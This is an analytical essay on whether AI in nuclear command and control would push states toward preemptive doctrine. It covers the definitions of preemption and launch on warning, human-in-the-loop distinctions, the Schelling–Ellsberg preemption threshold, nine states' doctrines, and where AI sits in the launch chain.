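# Whether AI Would Push Nuclear Doctrine Toward Preemption, and How Human Control Changes the Answer

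## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Nuclear doctrine is the set of principles on which a state decides when and how it would use its nuclear weapons. The best known is deterrence, in which a state discourages attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer ruinous retaliation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), dates the automation of many parts of the nuclear infrastructure to the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) could now help to detect attacks, track enemy weapons and advise commanders, and some analysts argue that it would turn forces built to retaliate into forces meant to strike first. Others commonly reply that only a machine able to launch nuclear weapons by itself could have that effect, and that having a human approve or supervise each launch prevents it.

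A state's nuclear doctrine includes both its declared doctrine, which is what it says about when it would use nuclear weapons, and its operational posture, which is what its forces, alert levels and plans equip it to do. The two can differ. A government that promises never to strike first may own missiles accurate enough for a first strike, and a new AI system can change that government's posture while its promise stays the same.

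### One crisis told four ways

Suppose that two nuclear-armed rivals, Norland and Tarsia, are quarrelling over a strait.

In one version of the story, Norland's leaders expect no attack this year, but they expect Tarsia to have enough new missiles within five years to threaten every Norland base, so they destroy Tarsia's missile fields now. This is a preventive strike, which aims to stop a threat that may arise later.

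In another version, Tarsian mobile launchers leave their garrisons overnight. Norland's leaders conclude that an attack is hours away, and they fire first. This is preemption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. The strike is preemptive because the leaders hold that belief, even if it is mistaken.

Norland could instead wait until its satellites report missiles rising from Tarsia, then launch its own before Tarsia's land. Analysts call this launch on warning.

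Norland could instead wait through the attack and fire back with its surviving submarines. That reply is a second strike, and a state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani called a secure second strike the cornerstone of deterrence, because a first strike on a state that has one would be suicidal.

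A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. The term covers attacks at any time, so Norland's preventive and preemptive strikes would both be counterforce attacks if meant to prevent Tarsian missile launches, as they are here. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that such an attack is nearly impossible because the attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy the silos before the enemy can launch from them. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether that will stay true.

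Launch on warning needs more care than the other terms. It is retaliation, and a state that adopts it has not decided to start a nuclear war. But the decision to launch depends on sensors, and the time for it "may compress to mere minutes", according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. If Norland's satellites detect a Tarsian missile that isn't there, Norland's "retaliation" is the first nuclear attack of the war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 book reissued as Schelling (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, any change that makes one error rarer makes the other more common.

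The literature does not use these terms consistently. Horowitz defines strategic stability as the absence of pressure to launch a "preventive strike", then two sentences later writes "preemptive strike" for the same pressure. Elsewhere he describes a preemptive strike "in response to a false warning", which would be launch on warning if the warning concerned missiles already in flight. These slips do little harm to his argument, but they matter a good deal when judging whether a state's doctrine has become preemptive, because a state that moves to launch on warning has become more dangerous without adopting a policy of striking first.

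### In, over and out of the loop

Every nuclear launch passes through a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures it uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and transmit the order. Writers on military AI describe the human's place in such a system in terms of a "loop". In November 2012, the US Department of Defense gave the distinctions behind this term official wording in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, although the directive does not use the word "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the directive's terms to the popular ones.

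A human is *in the loop* when a weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator". The directive calls such a system semi-autonomous. The system may still find, track and rank targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot. Applied to nuclear weapons, the rule requires human approval before any launch but still allows a great deal of AI.

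A human is *over the loop* of a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The machine selects and engages targets by itself, and the operator has "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. In the nuclear case, the launch goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Most writers say "on the loop", but the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data-protection regulator, the PDPC, uses "over the loop" and gives "human-on-the-loop" as a synonym. It describes a person in a monitoring role who can take over when something goes wrong. Its example is a driver who changes the route while the satellite navigation is running.

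With the human *out of the loop*, the system can launch, once activated, with no human able to approve or stop it. This is full autonomy in the strict sense. The directive's term, "autonomous weapon system", is broader. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", and the Pentagon expressly includes supervised systems. An American official who speaks of an autonomous weapon may therefore mean one that a human can still veto. The 2023 revision kept this broad definition. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the new text, which replaces "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised", and Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the revision kept the old definition.

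These terms need care when applied to nuclear weapons, which the directive does not mention. Its definitions depend on who selects a target, whereas the nuclear dispute is mostly about who authorises a launch. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, applies the same three positions to nuclear weapons but reports no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations. Being "in the loop" has also historically meant more than giving final approval. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says the human also checked and analysed what the NC3 systems reported and dealt with technical faults. An AI system could take over all of that checking while a human still gave the final approval.

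The categories can also blur in practice. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that overwhelmed operators may rely so heavily on a machine's proposals that they cede their judgment to it, so that a human in the loop is in effect only on the loop. Human Rights Watch went further and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to have any effect.

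### The claim, the reply and its two halves

According to the claim, AI makes war faster or hidden weapons easier to find, which makes leaders fear losing their nuclear forces before they can use them. To avoid that, they shift their doctrine toward firing early and, at the extreme, toward firing first.

Horowitz reviews two versions of the claim without endorsing either. In the first, drones and algorithms that merge data from many sensors might follow truck-mounted missile launchers in near real time, and sensors at sea chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, might detect missile submarines as they pass. A state that lost confidence in its launchers and submarines could feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. In the second, AI speeds up conventional war, and leaders may fear losing before they have had time to consider nuclear weapons. They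 may then adopt launch on warning or give subordinates launch authority in advance. Only the first version leads to preemption. The second leads to a hair-trigger form of retaliation, so it does not by itself show a turn to preemption.

Other writers make stronger claims. James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, wrote in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) that AI-processed intelligence could help commanders anticipate an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike "and thus more rapidly preempt" them, though he added that better information might also give commanders more time to decide. An article in The New Republic warns that AI may make preemptive strikes on nuclear forces easier through "left of launch" methods, which aim to disable missiles before anyone fires them. Luba Zatsepina argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) that the effect depends on how a state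 already thinks about deterrence, and notes that Russian strategic culture has historically emphasized pre-emption. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what Russia has installed. The whole debate shares this weakness. According to Horowitz, the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to assess empirically.

Horowitz also expects states that already trust their second-strike forces to avoid dangerous uses of AI, and states that feel vulnerable to be more tempted by them. If he is right, fear for these forces is a cause of risky uses of AI as well as a result.

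The reply is that none of this happens unless AI can launch the weapons. People more often assume this than argue for it in detail. The non-profit NTI comes close to this view. It singles out fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems, meaning weapons that steer themselves and identify their own targets, as unreliable and potentially destabilising, and proposes banning them until the technology is proven. This case against full autonomy leaves open whether less autonomous AI is safe.

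The reply raises two separate questions. The first is whether full autonomy is *sufficient* for preemption, so that a state that gave a machine launch authority would thereby have a doctrine of striking first. The second is whether full autonomy is *necessary*, so that a state that kept humans in charge of every launch could not drift toward striking first. The reply depends on necessity. An automatic system built purely for retaliation would refute sufficiency but not the reply. An article in War on the Rocks describes the Soviet Perimeter system in these terms, as "fundamentally defensive".

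Several authors reject the claim that AI would raise the risk of nuclear war only if machines controlled the launch. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, quoted in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), said that new AI capabilities "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate", and so could make war more likely while humans remained nominally in control. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, says that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a launch to machines, but argues that AI still raises the risk that humans will choose war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Ford thinks fully autonomous nuclear weapons are "not terribly likely" and worries more about AI in conventional war. An AI-planned campaign might strike command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim's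 leaders might then feel that they must use their nuclear weapons or lose them. Johnson describes a hypothetical war over Taiwan in which advisory systems on each side recommend escalation, human leaders authorise every step, and neither side fields a fully autonomous weapon. This scenario shows that such a sequence is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

### The preemption threshold

These arguments all assume that a leader weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of striking. Schelling gave the problem its classic form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

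A short formula shows when such a fear is strong enough to act on. Let *A* be the loss a state suffers if the enemy strikes it first, *B* the loss it suffers from retaliation after striking first itself, and *q* the chance, as its leaders see it, that the enemy is about to strike. Count peace as no loss. Leaders who wait then expect to lose *q* × *A*. Leaders who strike first expect to lose *B*, whatever the enemy had intended. Striking first looks better when *qA* is larger than *B*, that is, when

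*q* > *B*/*A*.

The ratio *B*/*A* is the preemption threshold. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived a more general version in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the "critical risk". It reduces to *B*/*A* when the value of peace is set to zero.

If *A* is 100 and the enemy's surviving forces could still inflict a loss of 80, the threshold is 0.8, so striking first makes sense only if leaders put the chance of an attack above 0.8. If the enemy's forces are so exposed that the survivors could inflict a loss of only 20, the threshold is 0.2. Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 0.3 would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though their opinion of the enemy's intentions is the same in both.

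Ellsberg used this reasoning to argue against basing fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe, though they appeared to add strength. Soviet forces could destroy them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would add little to the retaliation Moscow had to fear (*B*). But they would do great harm in an American first strike, which would raise the Soviet loss from being struck first (*A*). The Soviet threshold would therefore fall, making an attack on the United States more likely. Missile submarines raise the threshold, because they can survive an attack and retaliate but add little to a first strike. Once *B* equals *A*, the threshold reaches 1, and even leaders certain of being attacked would gain nothing by striking first.

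Schelling's answer to whether mutual fear feeds on itself is less gloomy than the burglar example suggests. In his first model, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, peace is worth 1, suffering a surprise attack is worth −0.5 and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below the tipping point of 0.5, reasoning about what "he thinks that I think" adds nothing to the danger.

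The spiral does appear when Schelling adds imperfect warning systems. A state that feels more threatened accepts weaker evidence of an incoming attack, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival sees the added danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, so each side becomes more likely to start a war that neither wants. Launch on warning can therefore raise *q* for the other side even when the state that adopts it intends only to retaliate.

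Ellsberg claimed only that his scheme was "a machine for asking useful questions", and the formula has several limits. It omits the taboo on nuclear use, which might restrain leaders even when *q* is far above the threshold. It also ignores war aims and assigns no loss to peace, though leaders who are losing a conventional war may see waiting itself as a loss. It compares only two choices, but a state that can launch on warning has a third. Nobody in a crisis knows *A*, *B* or *q* precisely, so one adviser could put the threshold at 0.3 and another at 0.9, and neither could prove the other wrong.

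AI could affect this comparison in several ways. A warning or advisory system can raise or lower *q*. An enemy's tracking tools can raise *A* by exposing the forces a state relies on to retaliate, and the state's own tracking tools can lower *B* by finding the enemy's retaliatory forces. In each of these cases, a person still makes the comparison. Under full autonomy, no person does, and the system follows whatever launch rule its designers wrote beforehand.

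## Establish how preemptive the doctrine already is

Anyone who says AI has pushed a state toward preemption needs to know how preemptive its doctrine already was. Several nuclear doctrines allowed early or first use long before anyone thought of adding AI, and one of the nine nuclear-armed states has a law that explicitly permits preemption.

### How to read a doctrine

The most useful thing to look for in a declared doctrine is the trigger, which is what must happen before the state may use nuclear weapons. A doctrine may allow nuclear use after enemy weapons have landed, while they are in flight, or when leaders only expect them. It is preemptive if it allows use in the last case.

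The most common mistake in reading nuclear doctrine is to confuse first use with preemption, and Russia's doctrine, which is published in full, shows the difference. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) reserves the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if it creates "a critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version set a higher bar, a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The 2024 text lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies, which is launch on warning. The others are a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border, an attack with weapons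 of mass destruction, an attack that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and the conventional attack described above. In all five, the enemy has already acted. Russia could well be the first to use nuclear weapons under this text, but no clause permits a strike on an enemy who is merely about to attack.

A state's forces also need careful interpretation. Missiles on high alert suit launch on warning and a surprise first strike equally well, so high alert is weak evidence of which one a state intends. Low alert is more informative, because a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has to bring them together before it can strike, and the enemy may notice. Accuracy matters because a warhead must land very close to a hardened silo to destroy it, while almost any missile can hit a city. Early-warning satellites and radars support launch on warning because they detect missiles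 in flight, whereas preemption depends on intelligence about the enemy's preparations.

Military exercises sometimes reveal options that published doctrine omits. *Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack* (Velez-Green, 2018) reports that Russia's military practised preemptive strikes at least five times between July 2015 and August 2017, but left them out of Zapad-2017, a major exercise. Several of the drills included crews of the Iskander-M, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The drills therefore show that Russia has a preemptive option, but not that the option is nuclear. War plans are mostly secret, and Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of Russia's General Staff, said that any authorisation of preemption would be in the classified part of the doctrine.

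A state's written nuclear doctrine often doesn't match its forces. Leaders can change a text quickly, or ignore it. Kim Jong-un "does not need laws to launch a nuclear strike", the researcher Cheong Seong-chang told the Taipei Times (2022). Forces take years to build, and they limit what leaders can do at any given moment. Forces are therefore a sensible guide to what a state *could* do, and texts to what its leaders have been willing to authorise. A pledge never to strike first is most credible when the state's forces would make a first strike difficult.

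### The nine states compared

The table gives each state's declared position and the text or statement it rests on. Six states allow first use, two renounce it, and Israel has no declared position.

| State | First use | Launch on warning | Known preemptive options | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed in extreme circumstances | Has the ability; says it does not rely on it | Counterforce weapons and plans; no declared policy of preemption | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 |
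| Russia | Allowed, including against some conventional attacks | Yes | None in the published text; has practised preemptive strikes with missiles that can carry either warhead | *Fundamentals*, November 2024 |
| China | Renounced | Appears to be building the ability | None declared | White papers, May and November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Allowed in extreme circumstances of self-defence | No; missiles normally need several days' notice to fire | None known | Standing government policy |
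| France | Allowed, including a single "final warning" strike | No declared policy | None known; the warning strike is for a conflict already under way | Presidential speech, 2020 |
| India | Renounced, except in reply to chemical or biological attack | No declared policy | None declared; analysts dispute its counterforce aims | Cabinet statement, 2003 |
| Pakistan | Allowed | No declared policy; weak early warning | None declared; short-range weapons to stop an Indian invasion | Official statements; no full published doctrine |
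| Israel | No declared position | Unknown | Unknown | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Allowed | No declared policy; weak early warning | Yes, when it judges an attack imminent | Law of September 2022 |

The American entry is the oldest of those for the three largest arsenals. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the United States issued no official review of its nuclear posture in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether policy has changed.

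Both of China's 2025 white papers repeat its pledge of no first use, but the November paper also describes work on "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Saalman reports that China is thought to be fielding a layered network of sensors, including early-warning satellites. China has also built more than 300 missile silos in three desert fields, which outside analysts found in satellite images in 2021. Because an enemy knows where the silos are, one way to avoid losing the missiles inside is to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive. The silos and satellites together therefore suggest a move to launch on warning. This is not preemption, because the enemy would already have launched, and Chinese military writers do not regard it as a breach of the pledge. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treated a launch after the enemy's missiles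 had taken off, but before they landed, as consistent with no first use.

India's case is closer to true preemption. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in a 2016 book that India might find it useful to strike first if it were certain that a nuclear-armed adversary was about to launch. In 2019 the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was acquiring more accurate missiles and better surveillance than a purely retaliatory force needs, and that some officials were attracted to counterforce strikes on Pakistan. Sceptics reply that India cannot find and destroy nearly all of Pakistan's mobile launchers, as such a strike would require, and that more accurate missiles are a normal product of modernisation. India's official no-first-use pledge has not changed, and its counterforce capability is growing but probably still inadequate. Menon's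 remark is nonetheless evidence that senior people have considered preemption.

### How preemption lost ground in the Cold War

The first integrated US nuclear war plan, which took effect in 1961, included an option to launch the whole force before a Soviet attack arrived. That option looked less attractive as the Soviet arsenal grew. At a National Security Council meeting in September 1963, President Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. General Leon Johnson, who was presenting a study of the question, said they would be, because enough Soviet weapons would survive. Kennedy concluded that preemption was not possible for the United States.

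Soviet planners also initially hoped to strike first if war seemed certain, but over the following decade they moved toward launch on warning and retaliation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the threat of mutual destruction led both governments to "deprioritize" preemption in their war plans. "Deprioritize" is accurate because both sides kept their counterforce weapons. The growth of both arsenals had pushed the preemption threshold close to 1.

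### Russia's debate about bringing it back

Velez-Green counted at least 18 articles in favour of preemption published from 2007 to 2017 in *Military Thought*, in effect the house journal of Russia's General Staff. His earlier study for the Washington think tank CNAS, *The Unsettling View From Moscow* (2017), sets out the strategists' reasoning. They expected a future war with NATO to move very fast and to reach targets throughout Russia from the first hours. They doubted that defences could stop such an attack, and thought that if NATO struck first, Russia might have few means of retaliation left and no way to regain the initiative. They concluded that Russia should be ready to strike as soon as an attack on its vital interests looked imminent.

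Much of this debate was not about nuclear weapons. Most of the articles did not specify the kind of weapon, at least three endorsed non-nuclear strikes, and one argued strongly for nuclear preemption. Some writers wanted to hit NATO's aircraft, ships and command networks, while others proposed hitting power stations to frighten Western publics out of a war. They also used "preemption" more loosely than Western writers do, since it could include strikes early in a war.

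Preemption had senior support in Russia. In 2009 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, said that a preemptive nuclear strike on an aggressor was "not excluded" in situations critical to national security. But the public doctrine of 2010 did not mention such a strike. Russian media reported that the military lobbied for preemption again before the 2014 doctrine, which also left it out. Velez-Green inferred that preemption had powerful opponents in Moscow, though open sources did not identify them or their objections.

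Vladimir Putin returned to the subject on 9 December 2022. TASS's *Russia may borrow US idea of disarming strike* reports that he described an American system for attacking command centres "with modern high-tech means" and said Russia might consider borrowing such ideas. BNN Bloomberg's *Putin Says Russia May Add Nuclear First Strike to Strategy* (2022) quotes him as adding, "We're thinking about this." That headline overstates his words, since the American approach he cited relied on high-accuracy missiles and he announced no decision. Nearly two years later he approved the 2024 *Fundamentals*, which lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack but still contained no clause on imminent attack. Anyone who read the speech as a plan would therefore have been wrong about Russia's declared doctrine, and the speech is weak evidence for a secret plan, though one remains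 possible.

### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has travelled furthest. In 2006 its Foreign Ministry said that the country would "never use nuclear weapons first". By January 2016 the pledge held only as long as hostile forces did not encroach on its sovereignty, as Kurata, in *Formation and Evolution of Kim Jong Un's "Nuclear Doctrine*, records. A law of 2013 gave the weapons the tasks of deterring and retaliating against attack. In September 2022 a new law replaced it, with five conditions for nuclear use, which CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarises:

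1. An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has happened or is imminent.
2. A nuclear or non-nuclear strike on the leadership or the nuclear command has happened or is imminent.
3. A lethal military attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent.
4. Nuclear use is operationally unavoidable to stop a war expanding and to seize the initiative.
5. A catastrophic crisis threatens the state's existence and the people's safety.

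CSIS describes all five as conditions for a "preemptive" strike, which is too broad. The first three are preemptive because they include the words "or is imminent." The last two permit first use in a war or a crisis even if nobody expects an attack. The Taipei Times quoted the leadership clause without its mention of an imminent attack, so a reader of that article alone would miss what makes the clause preemptive.

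The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quotes the best-known sentence of North Korea's nuclear law, under which a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow a plan "decided in advance". The strike would not be preemptive, because the attack that triggers it has already begun, but it could still be the first nuclear use of the war if that attack was conventional. Unlike the law's preemptive clauses, this one does not require a judgment that an attack is coming.

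Specialists disagree about what "automatically" means. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that North Korea probably has in mind something like Russia's Perimeter system and will try to build it in the long term. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) instead connects the law to plans for passing launch authority down to the nuclear command in wartime. North Korea's constitution, as amended in March 2026, gives that reading some support. Article 89 says that Kim may delegate the use of nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organisation, though it adds no new preemptive trigger. North Korea posted the full text online only in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic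 Posture* (2026) treats delegation as a new model, but 38 North thinks it "highly probable" that Article 89 merely publicises existing plans.

North Korea's forces partly match its nuclear law. The law requires them to be ready to launch on order in any circumstances, according to South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons and describes regular simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. But Lee considers the country's early warning weak. Its leaders have allowed themselves to act if they believe an attack is imminent, but they have poor means of checking that belief.

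### What moved these doctrines

The Russian and North Korean cases both involve fear of losing the nuclear force or the people who command it. Russian strategists feared a disarming attack by precise conventional weapons and missile defences. Kim feared "decapitation", a strike meant to kill the leadership before it can give orders. According to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, he cited Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for preemptive strikes on the North's missiles, when the 2022 law passed. Jun warns that two preemptive doctrines now face each other on the peninsula, which is close to Schelling's burglar problem. The Cold War case also fits this pattern, since preemption lost its appeal once each side's ability to retaliate looked secure.

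Fear is only part of the explanation for preemptive doctrine. Russian officers voiced it for a decade without getting preemption into a public doctrine, possibly because Russia's large force is spread across submarines, mobile launchers and silos and would be hard to destroy completely. North Korea has a much smaller arsenal and one indispensable decision-maker. But a threat to fire early can also be useful to a state that does not expect an attack, and North Korea had motives besides fear. Cheong thought the law served to justify nuclear use in advance, and Han sees a strategy of coercing South Korea and delaying American intervention.

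AI had little to do with any of this. CNAS does include "certain autonomous weapons" among the technologies that might endanger Russia's nuclear forces, alongside cyberattack, anti-satellite weapons and fast conventional missiles. But that worry was about future American weapons and was part of a debate that had begun by 2007. North Korea's law predates Kim's instruction to develop AI for defence, which he gave at a party congress in February 2026.

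North Korea's automatic-launch clause was already more than three years old in May 2026, when The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented it as a revision. The article quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who called the US-Israeli attacks on Iran's leaders "the wake-up call" but allowed that the policy might have existed before. Analysts could easily credit AI with a change that has older causes, too. If Russia adopted a preemptive clause next year, after installing an AI warning system, the 18 articles and the lobbying of 2014 would already explain much of the change. To attribute it to AI, an analyst would need evidence that the new system altered what Russian leaders believed about an attack or about the safety of their forces, or that it gave them an option they had lacked. In North Korea, where the preemptive clauses already exist, AI could make preemption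 more likely without any change to the law, by making Kim quicker to judge that an attack is imminent.

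## Find where AI sits in the launch chain and what happens if no human acts

AI could do many jobs in nuclear command, and their effects on whether a state would strike first differ greatly. A program that reports an incoming attack can affect whether a leader orders a strike, while one that reroutes messages around a broken cable affects whether the order arrives.

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, listed them for the Arms Control Association in September 2025: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management covers the upkeep and deployment of the weapons. The other four make up the launch chain, which has seven links. In situation monitoring, sensors detect something and analysts assess whether it is an attack. In planning, staff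 prepare options. In decision-making, advisers recommend an option and a leader decides. In force direction, a network transmits the order and a missile or aircraft delivers the weapon.

### What AI does at each link

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, searched English, Russian and Chinese sources for the US State Department and rated how likely each use of AI was. Their research ended in 2022. They defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based programs of a kind that dates from the 1950s, so the uses they list as implemented are often ordinary automation.

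Newer evidence is patchier. Saalman's February 2026 survey covers the United States and China but not Russia, and many of the uses it lists are only potential. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on defending NC3 networks against cyberattack continues. ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI* adds the views of Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials who worked on nuclear arms control.

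The ratings below come from McDonnell and colleagues and describe 2022, except where the table names another source. "Exploring" means a state is seriously considering a use, and "pursuing" means it is actively working on one.

| Link | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software merges sensor data (definite); machine learning unclear | AI upgrade of warning radars (very likely pursuing) | AI for early warning (even odds of pursuing) |
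| Assessment | Language software to help judge the risk of aggression (probably exploring) | Models of the military and political situation (almost certainly in use) | AI to give command centres a shared picture (almost certainly pursuing) |
| Planning of options | Automatic retargeting of spare missiles (likely pursuing) | Automatic retargeting from headquarters (almost certainly in use) | Nothing clear beyond missile guidance |
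| Advice | Strategic Command says it will use AI to speed up decisions (2025 testimony, in Saalman) | Decision aids, many of them probably simple (almost certainly in use) | Data merging to speed up command (very likely exploring) |
| Decision | No known AI role | No known AI role, though questions remain about the Perimeter system | No known AI role |
| Transmission | Automated emergency messages (in use); AI for network defence (continuing in 2026, according to Scharre and Depp) | Automated launch orders (almost certainly in use) | Automated command of land-based missiles (almost certainly in use) |
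| Delivery vehicle | No autonomous nuclear delivery systems (2026, Vaddi in ChinaTalk) | Image-matching guidance on some shorter-range weapons (very likely in use) | AI to make hypersonic weapons more accurate (almost certainly pursuing) |

The best-documented uses are mostly old technology. By the late 1950s, the American computer network SAGE was matching radar tracks of incoming bombers and directing fighters toward them. Russia's General Staff can retarget a missile by sending it the number of a stored flight plan, and the missile then selects its course within 10 to 15 seconds. Neither task needs machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated.

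Some of the other entries are informed guesses. McDonnell and colleagues thought automatic retargeting of spare missiles was likely, partly because it would be a logical feature for America's next land-based missile. They found no direct evidence in credible Chinese sources that China was pursuing AI for early warning, but they gave it even odds because China had complained about its early warning and was enthusiastic about military AI.

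The entry that matters most for preemption is Russia's modelling of the military and political situation, because such a model could lead officers to conclude, before anyone has launched anything, that war is coming. The National Defense Management Center, a command post in Moscow, almost certainly uses AI for this modelling. The evidence is a Russian news report from January 2020. McDonnell and colleagues found no evidence that the part of the centre that handles nuclear forces uses AI.

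Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is in tension with testimony that General Anthony Cotton gave that March as commander of US Strategic Command. Cotton promised that humans would keep authority over AI, but also spoke of moving "toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He was stating an intention, which doesn't show that Strategic Command has installed anything.

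AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3, and this is probably its most likely route to a president today. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. The same intelligence may inform a nuclear decision. The networks also overlap. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of the new command network for conventional forces. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

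### Which loop the human is in

A promise to keep "a human in the loop" means little unless the government specifies which steps it covers. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That wording covers the sensors and assessments that inform the decision, as well as the transmission of orders after it. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is one of the seven links in the launch chain. China's arms control paper of November 2025 refers only to human control over "relevant weapons systems", and Saalman notes that it does not single out nuclear ones.

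Different steps in the launch chain can have different rules for human control. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then headed the US military's Northern Command, told Congress that he favoured a human on the loop for detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster than people. A government could adopt that arrangement and still require the president's approval for every launch. Software would then determine what counted as an attack unless a supervisor stepped in, and the president would decide whether to launch. Hruby and Miller estimate that an attack by land-based long-range missiles would leave about 15 minutes for a decision. No president could personally check the satellite data in that time.

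The same gap can open after the decision. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region could then make dozens of decisions as they find and attack targets, without anyone approving the individual strikes. Vaddi presents this as a question for perhaps 30 years from now, at least for nuclear weapons. The question could arise sooner with conventional drones.

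### The test of the silent human

The degrees of human control differ in what happens if the human is silent, dead, cut off or late. If a launch requires human approval, the weapons stay where they are, but if a human is over the loop, the launch goes ahead. Under full autonomy, the human's silence makes no difference because the system doesn't need human input.

A leader who approves a launch late can still fire whatever weapons have survived, but a late veto achieves nothing because, as Hruby and Miller point out, ballistic missiles do not communicate with humans after launch.

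The test has to cover everyone who holds authority. India's government, for example, approves alternative chains of command for retaliation, so the prime minister's death would not necessarily leave the force without orders. A state passes the test for required approval only if its weapons do not launch when the leader, the successors and any officers with delegated authority all give no order.

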